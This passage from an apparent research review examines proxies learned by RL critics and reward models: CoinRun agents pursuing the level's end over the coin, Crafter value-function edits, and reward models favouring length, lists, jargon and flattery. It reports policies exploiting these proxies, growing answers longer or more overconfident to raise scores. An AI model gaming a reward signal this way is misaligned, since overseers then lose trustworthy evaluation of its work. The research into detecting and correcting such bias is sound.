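The most tightly controlled test went the other way. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, trained simulated traders on a reward made up of returns minus penalties for losses, trading and risk. Both versions had the same critic with four outputs, the same starting parameters and the same total reward. They differed in what the critic had to get right. If δ₁ to δ₄ are the errors of the four outputs, the two losses are

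component version: ½(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + δ₄²)

total version: ½(δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄)²

Errors of +3 and −3 in two outputs give a loss of 9 in the component version and zero in the total version, where they cancel. Training in the total version can therefore focus entirely on making the sum accurate, but the separate outputs need not match the parts of the reward.

Over 30 paired runs, the component version did worse when market risk shifted during the test. Its risk-adjusted return was about 0.0006 percentage points lower per time step, and its largest loss from a peak was greater by 1.5 per cent of the account. The critic had only 468 parameters, and a bigger network might predict the parts without predicting the sum less accurately. SAC-D matched ordinary SAC, but only after its two repairs.

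Developers could avoid this drawback by using an ordinary critic to guide the policy and training separate component outputs only for inspection. But the components would then add up to a different estimate from the one that guides the policy, and they might not show why that estimate is high for a given action.

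## CoinRun and Crafter: value estimates tested by changing the scene

A critic with separate outputs shows how much of its estimate comes from each part of the reward, but not which features of the scene the estimate depends on. In a video game, researchers can test this directly by moving or deleting an object, running the network on the altered scene and seeing whether the value changes. Most experiments of this kind, in the games CoinRun and Crafter, examined agents that had finished training. One Crafter experiment followed a value function through training, and another experiment, in a small grid world, followed a policy.

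### Attributing the value to objects

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, jumping over chasms and dodging enemies and buzzsaws. A program generates each level, so the agent can't memorise a route. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the value function therefore estimates the chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for every step still to go. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the value is about 90 per cent of the bonus.

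In 2020, researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about two billion steps and studied which objects its value estimate depended on. The network takes in one image of 64 by 64 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in the image. It then outputs a policy and a value estimate. The researchers concentrated on the third layer because they found it much harder to recognise anything in the others. This layer has 32 channels, each a map of where one pattern occurs.

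They began by splitting the network at that layer. If A(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, the value is V(x) = F(A(x)), where F is everything the later layers do. They then divided the value among the activations with a method called integrated gradients:

contribution of activation i = Aᵢ × (average slope of F with respect to activation i, as all activations rise together from zero to A(x))

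The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the value estimate for this image and the estimate when the layer's activations are all zero. In practice, the team averaged the slope at ten points between zero and the layer's actual activations.

Averaging the slope matters because an effect can level off. Suppose the value rises by 0.1 as a coin detector's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the activation in some image is 2, the slope there is zero, so a method that used only the final slope would attribute none of the value to the coin detector. The average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.05, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the full 0.1 increase.

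The team computed these contributions for a few thousand frames and condensed the 32 channels into eight features, using a method that approximates a large table with a few recurring patterns. They named each feature by looking at the image patches that triggered it most strongly. Some features responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies, and others to the edges of platforms. Coins usually raised the value, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

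The features also helped explain sudden errors. In one frame, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To check that the features mattered, the team edited the network. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of 32 channels. They altered the next layer's weights so that, before using the activations a at any position, it removes the part that lies along v:

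a becomes a − v(v·a) / ‖v‖²

They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
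| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit caused the failures expected from the feature's name and hardly any others. Enemies can turn round, which probably explains the extra collisions with right-moving ones. But removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39 per cent of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws caused, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the method missed. Further editing raised the figure to about half before the agent's other abilities suffered. The contribution of the "buzzsaw" feature may therefore leave out much of how buzzsaws affect the value estimate.

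Collisions measure only the policy. The value output shares the edited layers with the policy, so the edits probably changed the value as well, but the table doesn't show by how much. The team also didn't blind the agent to coins. The coin is always at the end of the level, while buzzsaws and enemies appear in different places from level to level.

### Agents trained on more levels

The same team trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers then judged how consistently each agent's features picked out the same objects and whether the features' effects on the value estimate made sense. The table gives averages over both agents, and the feature ratings are also averaged over both researchers.

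| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its own training levels, so training performance did not reveal the difference. The team found that the value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, and that its features responded to irrelevant background objects. They concluded that the agent had probably memorised how many steps remained. The scenery then served as a proxy for progress that was useless on a new level.

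The judgements of which features are interpretable are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other called 8.75 per cent. The experiment compares finished agents, so we can't tell whether an agent trained on 100,000 levels relied on scenery early in training and later stopped.

The team suggested that recognisable features appear only where the training data vary enough, but called this idea highly unproven. If it is right, even 100,000 levels would not produce a recognisable feature for which end the coin is at, because the coin is always at the same end, although everything else about the layout varies.

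### Two cues that always occur together

Every training level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by two points when the end of the level comes into view. As the 2020 paper pointed out, the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both give the right total, so the training data doesn't favor either. Regression has the same problem with variables that always change together.

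Attribution might seem to avoid the problem, since it examines the network itself and can report how that network splits the total. But it does so only for the scenes it is given. Let c be 1 when the network detects a coin and 0 otherwise, and let w do the same for the wall. Here are three possible value functions:

| Value | Coin and wall together | Attribution to coin and wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
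|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c + w) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c × w | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| c + w − c × w | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

All three functions give the same value on every training scene, and integrated gradients assigns the coin half the credit in each. But when the coin is in the middle of a level, the first function gives half the full value, the second gives zero and the third gives the full value. Attribution on ordinary levels would therefore not distinguish them, but comparing their outputs on one scene with a coin and no wall would.

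The same doubt applies to the names of the features. If every patch that triggers a feature contains a coin near a wall, the feature may detect coins in general or only coins near walls. The false alarm over the yellow-brown shape is consistent with both possibilities, since that shape was also next to a wall.

Researchers had already found problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a network. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed Atari games to test claims about agents that were based on these maps. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

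### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents dodged obstacles as well as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The team also tested the agent that the 2020 team had published, which did the same even though it had a feature named "coin" with a positive effect on its value estimate.

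Counting collected coins would have understated the failure, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental.

Koch and colleagues also examined the critic, because behaviour is direct evidence only about the policy. They took 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A small effect could still lie within the margin of error, and the averages could hide increases in some scenes and decreases in others. But the comparison separates the effect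 of the coin from that of the end of the level, which no analysis of ordinary levels could do, and nearly all of the increase in value came from the end of the level.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin would normally have been. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an agent trying to maximise this value would have stopped at the high-value spot or come back to it. The critic apparently relied on closeness to the wall, while the policy simply went right.

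The policy and the critic could differ because the agent doesn't use the critic's value estimate when it chooses a move. The critic only guides training, and in the training levels going right also brought the agent closer to the wall. So a policy running past the coin doesn't by itself show what its critic relies on, and testing an evaluator on a shifted test set requires recording the evaluator's own scores.

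### Attribution after the move

Koch's team also applied the 2020 team's attribution method to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had a positive effect on the value. One feature had clearly detected coins before, but now several responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive. The evidence was clearer in a plot of the value over one playthrough, where the value may have reacted to the coin but rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall.

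A member of the 2020 team agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but had several criticisms of the attribution:

- The published agent had learned on the original CoinRun, which displays the agent's speed as two grey squares in a corner of the image. The moved-coin levels came from a later version without the squares, so more had changed than the position of the coin.
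- The team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to measure their effects. The old coin feature might still have had some effect, but too little for the method to select it again. Keeping the features from ordinary levels and measuring them on the new ones would have tested this.
- A weaker effect could mean that the early layers no longer detected the coin so strongly, or that the later layers gave the detection less weight. Probably both had happened.
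- The patches used to name a feature are its most extreme examples. A feature that depends only slightly on coins could therefore have coins in most of its patches.

The first two criticisms make the disappearance of the coin's attribution hard to interpret, but they have little bearing on the comparison of 950 images, which did not depend on features.

Separate maps of how the value responds to each pixel highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Koch and colleagues found it hard to tell from these maps whether an object raised or lowered the value, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it. They concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

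### How often the goal has to move

If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the reward doesn't favour one over the other. Koch and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. At 2 per cent, the trained agents ran past the coin about a third as often as agents trained without moved coins, and the failures became rarer as the share grew. The coin doesn't have to move far, either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then handled coins placed anywhere in the level.

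Other tasks need a larger share of training levels in which the proxy and the real goal require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share may not be enough. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and these levels make up a share α of training, a policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 on each of them and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training ends with a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, that policy may pursue only the proxy.

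They tested this in three mazes. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner, and trained agents kept going to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The second maze, with keys and chests, also needed about 10 per cent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. The share needed in the corner maze also fell to 1 per cent when the training program repeated levels on which the agent did much worse than it could have.

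These comparisons are of finished policies, but Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed policies through training. They used a simpler version of the corner task, an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In one setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The policy first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, going through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. These changes were fairly sudden, with long stretches of stable behaviour between them.

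Here the intended factor did replace the proxy. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the team could compare the policy's behaviour with the best possible behaviour in all of them. The stages depended on the settings, and some runs went straight from the first to the last. If the cheese was always in the corner, the policy kept heading there.

Elliott and colleagues trained the policy without a value function. A CoinRun critic might go through similar stages once its training included levels with moved coins. Running the critic on the same altered scenes at every checkpoint could show whether it does.

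### Editing single objects in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this for a critic in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. In each episode, it earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 points for each unit of health it gains or loses. Some achievements depend on others. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and mining iron requires a stone pickaxe.

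The network receives symbols for the contents of each visible cell and for the agent's possessions and health, so researchers can change one entry without altering the others. This is rarely possible with a written answer. For their main tests, Naderi's team froze the network after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 episodes.

For the diamond test, they took the scene just before the agent first mined a diamond in each episode where it mined one. They made four versions of each scene by keeping or removing the iron pickaxe and keeping the diamonds or replacing them with stone. They left out 21 scenes in which the agent had the materials for another iron pickaxe. The version with both diamonds and pickaxe had the highest value in 3,330 of the remaining 3,483 scenes, or 95.61 per cent. Random values would put it first a quarter of the time.

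Naderi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectible. The test doesn't quite establish that a diamond counts only when the agent can mine it. A critic that always added 0.3 for a diamond and 0.1 for a pickaxe would value the four versions at 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and would pass every time. That critic is unlikely, because extra possessions usually lowered the value in other tests. A more direct measure would be

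(value added by the diamond with a pickaxe) − (value added by the diamond without one)

The "only" would be justified if the second term were near zero. But that term can be nonzero even for a perfect critic, because an agent without a pickaxe may be able to make one later.

The test for iron was similar, and the version with both iron and a stone pickaxe had the highest value in 87.67 per cent of scenes. The agent can eat plants only when they are ripe, so the team changed a ripe plant into an unripe one. The ripe plant had the higher value in 99.31 per cent of scenes, by 0.65 points on average.

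The water test compared how much visible water added to the value when the agent's health and water level were each high or low. In 82.25 per cent of scenes, water added a positive amount when both were low, and more than in any other condition. The figure for food was 83.24 per cent. These results support the idea that the value estimate relies on water and food in proportion to the agent's need, at least in scenes from just before the agent ate or drank.

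### Possessions as a sign of past rewards

The critic also relied on a cruder consideration, the agent's possessions. The value estimate started high and fell towards zero as the agent collected achievements, which makes sense because each achievement is rewarded only once. But the network has no memory, so it has to infer past rewards from the current scene. Naderi and colleagues swapped the possessions between an early and a late scene from each of 10,000 episodes. In 89.06 per cent of the episodes, both scenes had a lower value with the late possessions than with the early ones.

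An agent's inventory is usually a good proxy for the rewards it has already collected. An agent with an iron pickaxe, for example, must have earned the point for making it. But the proxy can mislead when the agent has used up its materials, because an emptier inventory suggests that more rewards remain. More training might refine this estimate, but a network without memory can't base it on a record of what the agent has done.

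A low value can be correct even when it goes with behaviour nobody wanted. In 69 per cent of the test episodes, the agent finally walked into lava, usually from a state with a negative value. The reward rules had no penalty for entering lava. Losing a unit of health and regaining it 20 steps later gives a net loss of about 0.02 points, because the discount of 0.99 per step shrinks the later gain. So when few achievements were left to collect, ending the episode could be the better choice. When the team trained another agent with a two-point penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava and succeeded more often with diamonds and plants.

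### How the response to diamonds developed

Naderi and colleagues tracked the critic through training by using it to score a fixed set of edited scenes at successive checkpoints and counting how often the values came out in the expected order. The results were noisy at checkpoints where the agent had never collected the relevant object. The share of correct orderings rose as the agent began to succeed. The table shows roughly when this happened by giving the percentage of episodes in which the agent earned each achievement.

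| Training steps | Collect iron | Make iron pickaxe | Collect diamond | Eat ripe plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 million | 76.5% | 35.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 billion | 93.4% | 74.4% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 98.3% | 96.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 94.4% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

By 100 million steps, the agent made iron pickaxes in a third of its episodes but hardly ever mined a diamond. The critic therefore had few examples from which to learn a diamond's value, and it probably began responding reliably to the combination of pickaxe and diamond only later.

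Unlike the CoinRun studies, this record combines edited scenes, a fixed test set and a series of checkpoints from one run. But the share of correct orderings can't show whether the critic went through a cruder stage in which any diamond raised the value, whether or not the agent could mine it, because the additive critic described above would score perfectly throughout. Plotting the diamond's average effect separately with and without the pickaxe would show whether this happened. If it did, the two effects would rise together at first and diverge only later.

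Even a widening gap could reflect better play rather than more accurate value estimates, like the rise of king safety in AlphaZero. A critic at 100 million steps that gave diamonds little value, with or without a pickaxe, could have been accurate for an agent that almost never mined them. One could check by running each checkpoint's policy from the edited scenes and comparing its returns with the critic's estimates.

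## Response length in reward models trained on human preferences

In reward models, which score written answers, length is the best-documented proxy, partly because it is easy to count. It can also be a good reason to prefer an answer. Instructions for changing a tyre, for example, have to include every step, so a version that leaves some out is both shorter and worse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore don't expect a reward model to ignore length, only that padding should never make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. How length affects the score also depends on the reward model's purpose. When Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained one on judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a refusal is short and usually harmless.

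### Three datasets from 2023

Singhal and colleagues' main experiments used three sets of preference pairs and a language model with seven billion parameters. That model is now old, but no later study has examined as closely how a reward model comes to favour longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
| Source of the preferences | Human annotators | Votes on a website | A model told to write better and worse answers |
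| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The team sampled eight answers to each prompt, correlated length with score within each set of eight, and averaged the correlations. The high figures therefore can't come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

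All three reward models beat the rule "longer is better" by 6 to 17 percentage points, so they had learned something besides that rule. The margin was smallest on WebGPT.

The last two rows of the table describe the next stage, in which the team trained a policy to raise the finished reward model's score. They sorted the policy's answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average score in each band before and after training. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, about 2 per cent of the gain, so nearly all of it came from moving to longer answers. The 2 per cent is rough because few bands contained many answers from both before and after training. When the team held the policy closer to its starting point, so that the bands overlapped more, the within-band share was 15 per cent, which still leaves length accounting for most of the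 gain. The reward model stayed fixed throughout this stage, so these figures show what the policy exploited but not how the reward model's weights developed.

The team also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the original policy's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain these results. Taking the longest of eight answers from the original policy gave even longer answers, which won only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD. Training on length must have changed the answers in other ways as well.

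### Which pairs teach the model

To see where the preference for length came from, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through the training of the reward model. They trained for five passes over the data and, after each pass, recorded the model's confidence in each pair:

confidence = score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer

The researchers left out the first of the five passes because it was too noisy. They plotted each pair by the model's average confidence over the other four passes and by how much that confidence varied. Easy pairs have a high average. A strongly negative average means that the model repeatedly ranks the pair opposite to its label.

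Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the model never scored one response clearly above the other. On WebGPT, confident mistakes were about as common as confident correct predictions. On Stack and RLCD, the pairs whose confidence varied more tended to be ones the model got right.

The team then grouped the pairs by average confidence and checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one. The share rose steadily with confidence. The preferred answer was usually longer in pairs the model got confidently right, but in pairs it got confidently wrong, it had usually given the higher score to a longer answer that people had rejected.

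Pairs with confidence near zero teach the model little, even though they produce larger gradients on the scores than easy pairs do. Under the usual loss, the size of this gradient is 1 − sigmoid(confidence), which is 0.5 at a confidence of zero and about 0.05 at three. Presumably the gradients from undecided pairs largely cancel, because a detail that helps an answer in one pair hurts it in another, while the gradient on length is small but consistent across the whole dataset.

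Two further tests on RLCD fit this explanation. When the team removed the undecided pairs in the middle of the plot and trained on the rest, the plot kept its shape, so those pairs had contributed little to it. When they removed the easy pairs at the top, the remaining pairs moved towards zero, and the plot looked more like WebGPT's.

Reward models can apparently learn to favour length from unclear pairs too, not only from a small group of easy ones. The team trained reward models on roughly the half of each dataset where confidence had been low, and the correlation with length was still 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, not far below the original figures. If the easy pairs were the only source of the preference for length, removing them should have lowered the correlation much more.

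A pair can also lie near zero because its two answers are equally good. Annotators will then choose more or less at random, and the right confidence is zero. The link between confidence and length also does not prove that the model learned length first, because any model that gives length some weight will tend to be more confident when the preferred answer is longer.

The study followed training, but its plots can't show whether length came to matter less over time. They average over four passes through the data, which hides the order of any changes, and they omit the first pass, when a model would most likely start relying on a crude consideration. The reward models the team later used had trained for only one or two passes. Scoring a fixed set of padded and unpadded answers at many points in the first pass would show how the effect of length changed during that pass.

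### Training on balanced data

If longer answers win more often in the training data, an obvious remedy is to balance the data by length. Suppose the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200. Singhal and colleagues would drop 100 of the 300 pairs and balance every other length difference the same way, so that length alone can't predict which answer won.

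They also tried adding random pairings, in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer to some other prompt. Each cell in the table gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by its correlation with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
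| Random pairings added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the model's preference for length but also reduced its accuracy to 52.6 per cent. The test set had about 1,600 pairs, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.25 points, so this accuracy is barely distinguishable from guessing. This suggests that the model had never learned the intended factors.

That reading is too strong, because the original model beat the rule of choosing the longer answer. Adding random pairings halved the correlation with length without lowering accuracy, so a model could learn something besides length from these data. The balanced run shows what a new model learns when length doesn't predict which answer is preferred. An earlier model may have learned more while length was still predictive. Still, if the intended factors had been easy to learn from WebGPT, the balanced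 model should have learned them.

The clearest evidence that a reward model can learn without relying on length comes from Stack. The balanced reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, and it was still right 61.9 per cent of the time. A policy trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57 per cent of the time.

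On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward barely fell. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the length bias is harder to remove there, but part of the correlation could be legitimate. They measured it on newly sampled answers, and the more helpful of those may well have been longer. A model that had learned to recognise helpfulness from the balanced pairs would then still give longer answers higher scores. Scoring the same answers rewritten at different lengths would help separate the two explanations.

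### Newer models that penalise length

Recent reward models seem to rely on length much less, though the published figures are hard to compare. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. The chosen answers were 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five was chosen 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The team concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right.

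But this correlation pools all the prompts, which can be misleading. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1.0 and 0.8, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words that score 3.0 and 2.8. The pooled correlation is 0.94, yet the longer answer scores lower on both prompts. Only the comparison within a prompt affects which answer a developer would pick.

The same problem can make a failed correction look successful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published method that subtracts the average effect of length from the scores. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four of the newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three had stronger correlations with length than before.

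Fein and colleagues changed the length of answers directly. For each of a set of school maths problems, they took a correct answer and an incorrect one, both of fewer than 200 words on average, and had a language model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. They then checked how often five reward models preferred each correct version to the incorrect answer. An older model did no better than chance with the short version but often chose the padded one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have gone too far. (The padding may also have made the answers clumsier or introduced mistakes, which a good evaluator should penalise.)

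Skywork-Reward-V2 was among the models that penalised padding, but its scores on a general benchmark had a pooled correlation of +0.267 with response length. Although the two tests used different answers, someone who had seen only the correlation would have wrongly concluded that the model rewarded length.

Within prompts, the five models' correlations with length averaged 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 study. The prompts and answers differed, but the drop is large. Better training data probably explains much of it. The comparison is between finished models, not checkpoints from one run.

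Fein and colleagues also edited the models, as researchers had done to stop the CoinRun agent from detecting buzzsaws. They calculated the average difference between the models' internal states for padded and unpadded answers, and removed that direction from the state just before the final score. This lowered the average correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers then gave a correct answer 62.8 per cent of the time, up from 62.1.

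### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Length is one of several surface features that reward models favour. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting method to make 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with one answer in each pair having more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

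The reward models chose the padded answer 60.1 per cent of the time and the answer with a list 89.5 per cent of the time. The preference for lists was less of a problem because people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. The models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. How often a model chooses a feature is therefore a poor measure of whether it overvalues that feature, unless we also know how often people choose it.

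On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. The team looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. This could explain the reward models' preference for jargon, which people liked less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. It explains the preference for length less well, because length had about the same correlation with people's choices in both sets. The reward models may have exaggerated a weak pattern, or learned the preference from something that usually accompanies length.

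To correct this, the team added training pairs in which the rejected answer was rewritten to include more of the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. These comparisons are all between finished models.

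*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids rewriting by building a shifted test set from real votes on a public site where people compare chatbots, using pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A high score on such a set does not show that a model weighs length correctly. If the shorter answer always won, a model that simply penalises length would do very well, and a model that gives length the weight it deserves would do worse than usual. Testing on a matching set in which the longer answer won would identify the first model, because it would score poorly there.

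### Penalties on several features at once

Other corrections change the training loss. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduced a method called PRISM, which measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and flattery, and trains the reward model to minimise

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between score and features)

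K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ. When the features are similar, the preferred answer must therefore outscore the other by slightly more to reach the same loss, which gives more influence to pairs that the features don't distinguish. The second part penalises any correlation between the scores and the features in each batch of training data. The results depend on which features are listed. PRISM also measures helpfulness, and penalising a correlation between helpfulness and the scores would work against what the designers want.

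On the RM-Bench benchmark, the finished PRISM model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, but the model still seems to have relied heavily on style. It was right on 90.6 per cent of the easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and on 46.9 per cent of the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. An ordinary Skywork reward model of the same size had a similar gap, scoring 89.0 and 46.6 per cent. PRISM's average over the whole benchmark was slightly higher than Skywork's, at 71.0 per cent compared with 70.1.

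Even when a length penalty shortens answers, the policy may start exploiting something else. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot on the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. It also increased the chatbot's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and cut its accuracy on trivia questions from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

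Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. The team's explanation is that cutting words removes hedges first, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Some accuracy may also have been lost because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning. Someone who tracked only length would have seen the proxy decline and judged the correction a success.

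Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. They construct four starting policies for which the same corrected reward model gives identical test results, and show that training improves one policy cleanly, improves another with a side effect, shifts the third to a different proxy and makes the fourth worse. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers must measure several features of the policies' answers after training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported results to do this.

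### Drift over rounds of training

Many developers now train in rounds. In each round, the policy writes new answers, an evaluator picks the better ones, and the policy trains on those choices. A slight preference in the evaluator can build up over successive rounds.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, followed this over four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. They compared two standard methods. In one, a fixed reward model labelled the answers. In the other, the policy labelled its own, using a score implied by its probabilities:

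implied score = β × log(probability of the answer under the current policy / probability under a reference policy)

After each round, GPT-4o named the most prominent features of the policy's answers, such as clarity, conciseness or vividness. With both a fixed reward model and self-labelling, the mix of features moved away from that of the starting model. Average length rose from 1,409 characters to 1,709 with the fixed reward model and to 2,412 with self-labelling. Because the reward model was fixed, the drift in that case came entirely from the policy adapting to it.

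Unusually, the study also scored the implied evaluator on a fixed set of human comparisons over successive rounds of training. With both methods, more training made the evaluator noticeably less accurate on honesty and harmlessness, which the designers cared about. The test did not measure how much weight the evaluator gave to length, so it can't show whether length or something else took their place.

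To fix this, the team assigned each prompt a target feature, in the same proportions as in the original human data, and asked for that feature in the policy's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 47 to 73 per cent on harmlessness and from 63 to 81 per cent on honesty. Over four rounds, the average answer grew from 1,135 to 1,187 characters. The answers started shorter than those from the standard methods, but they also grew much less.

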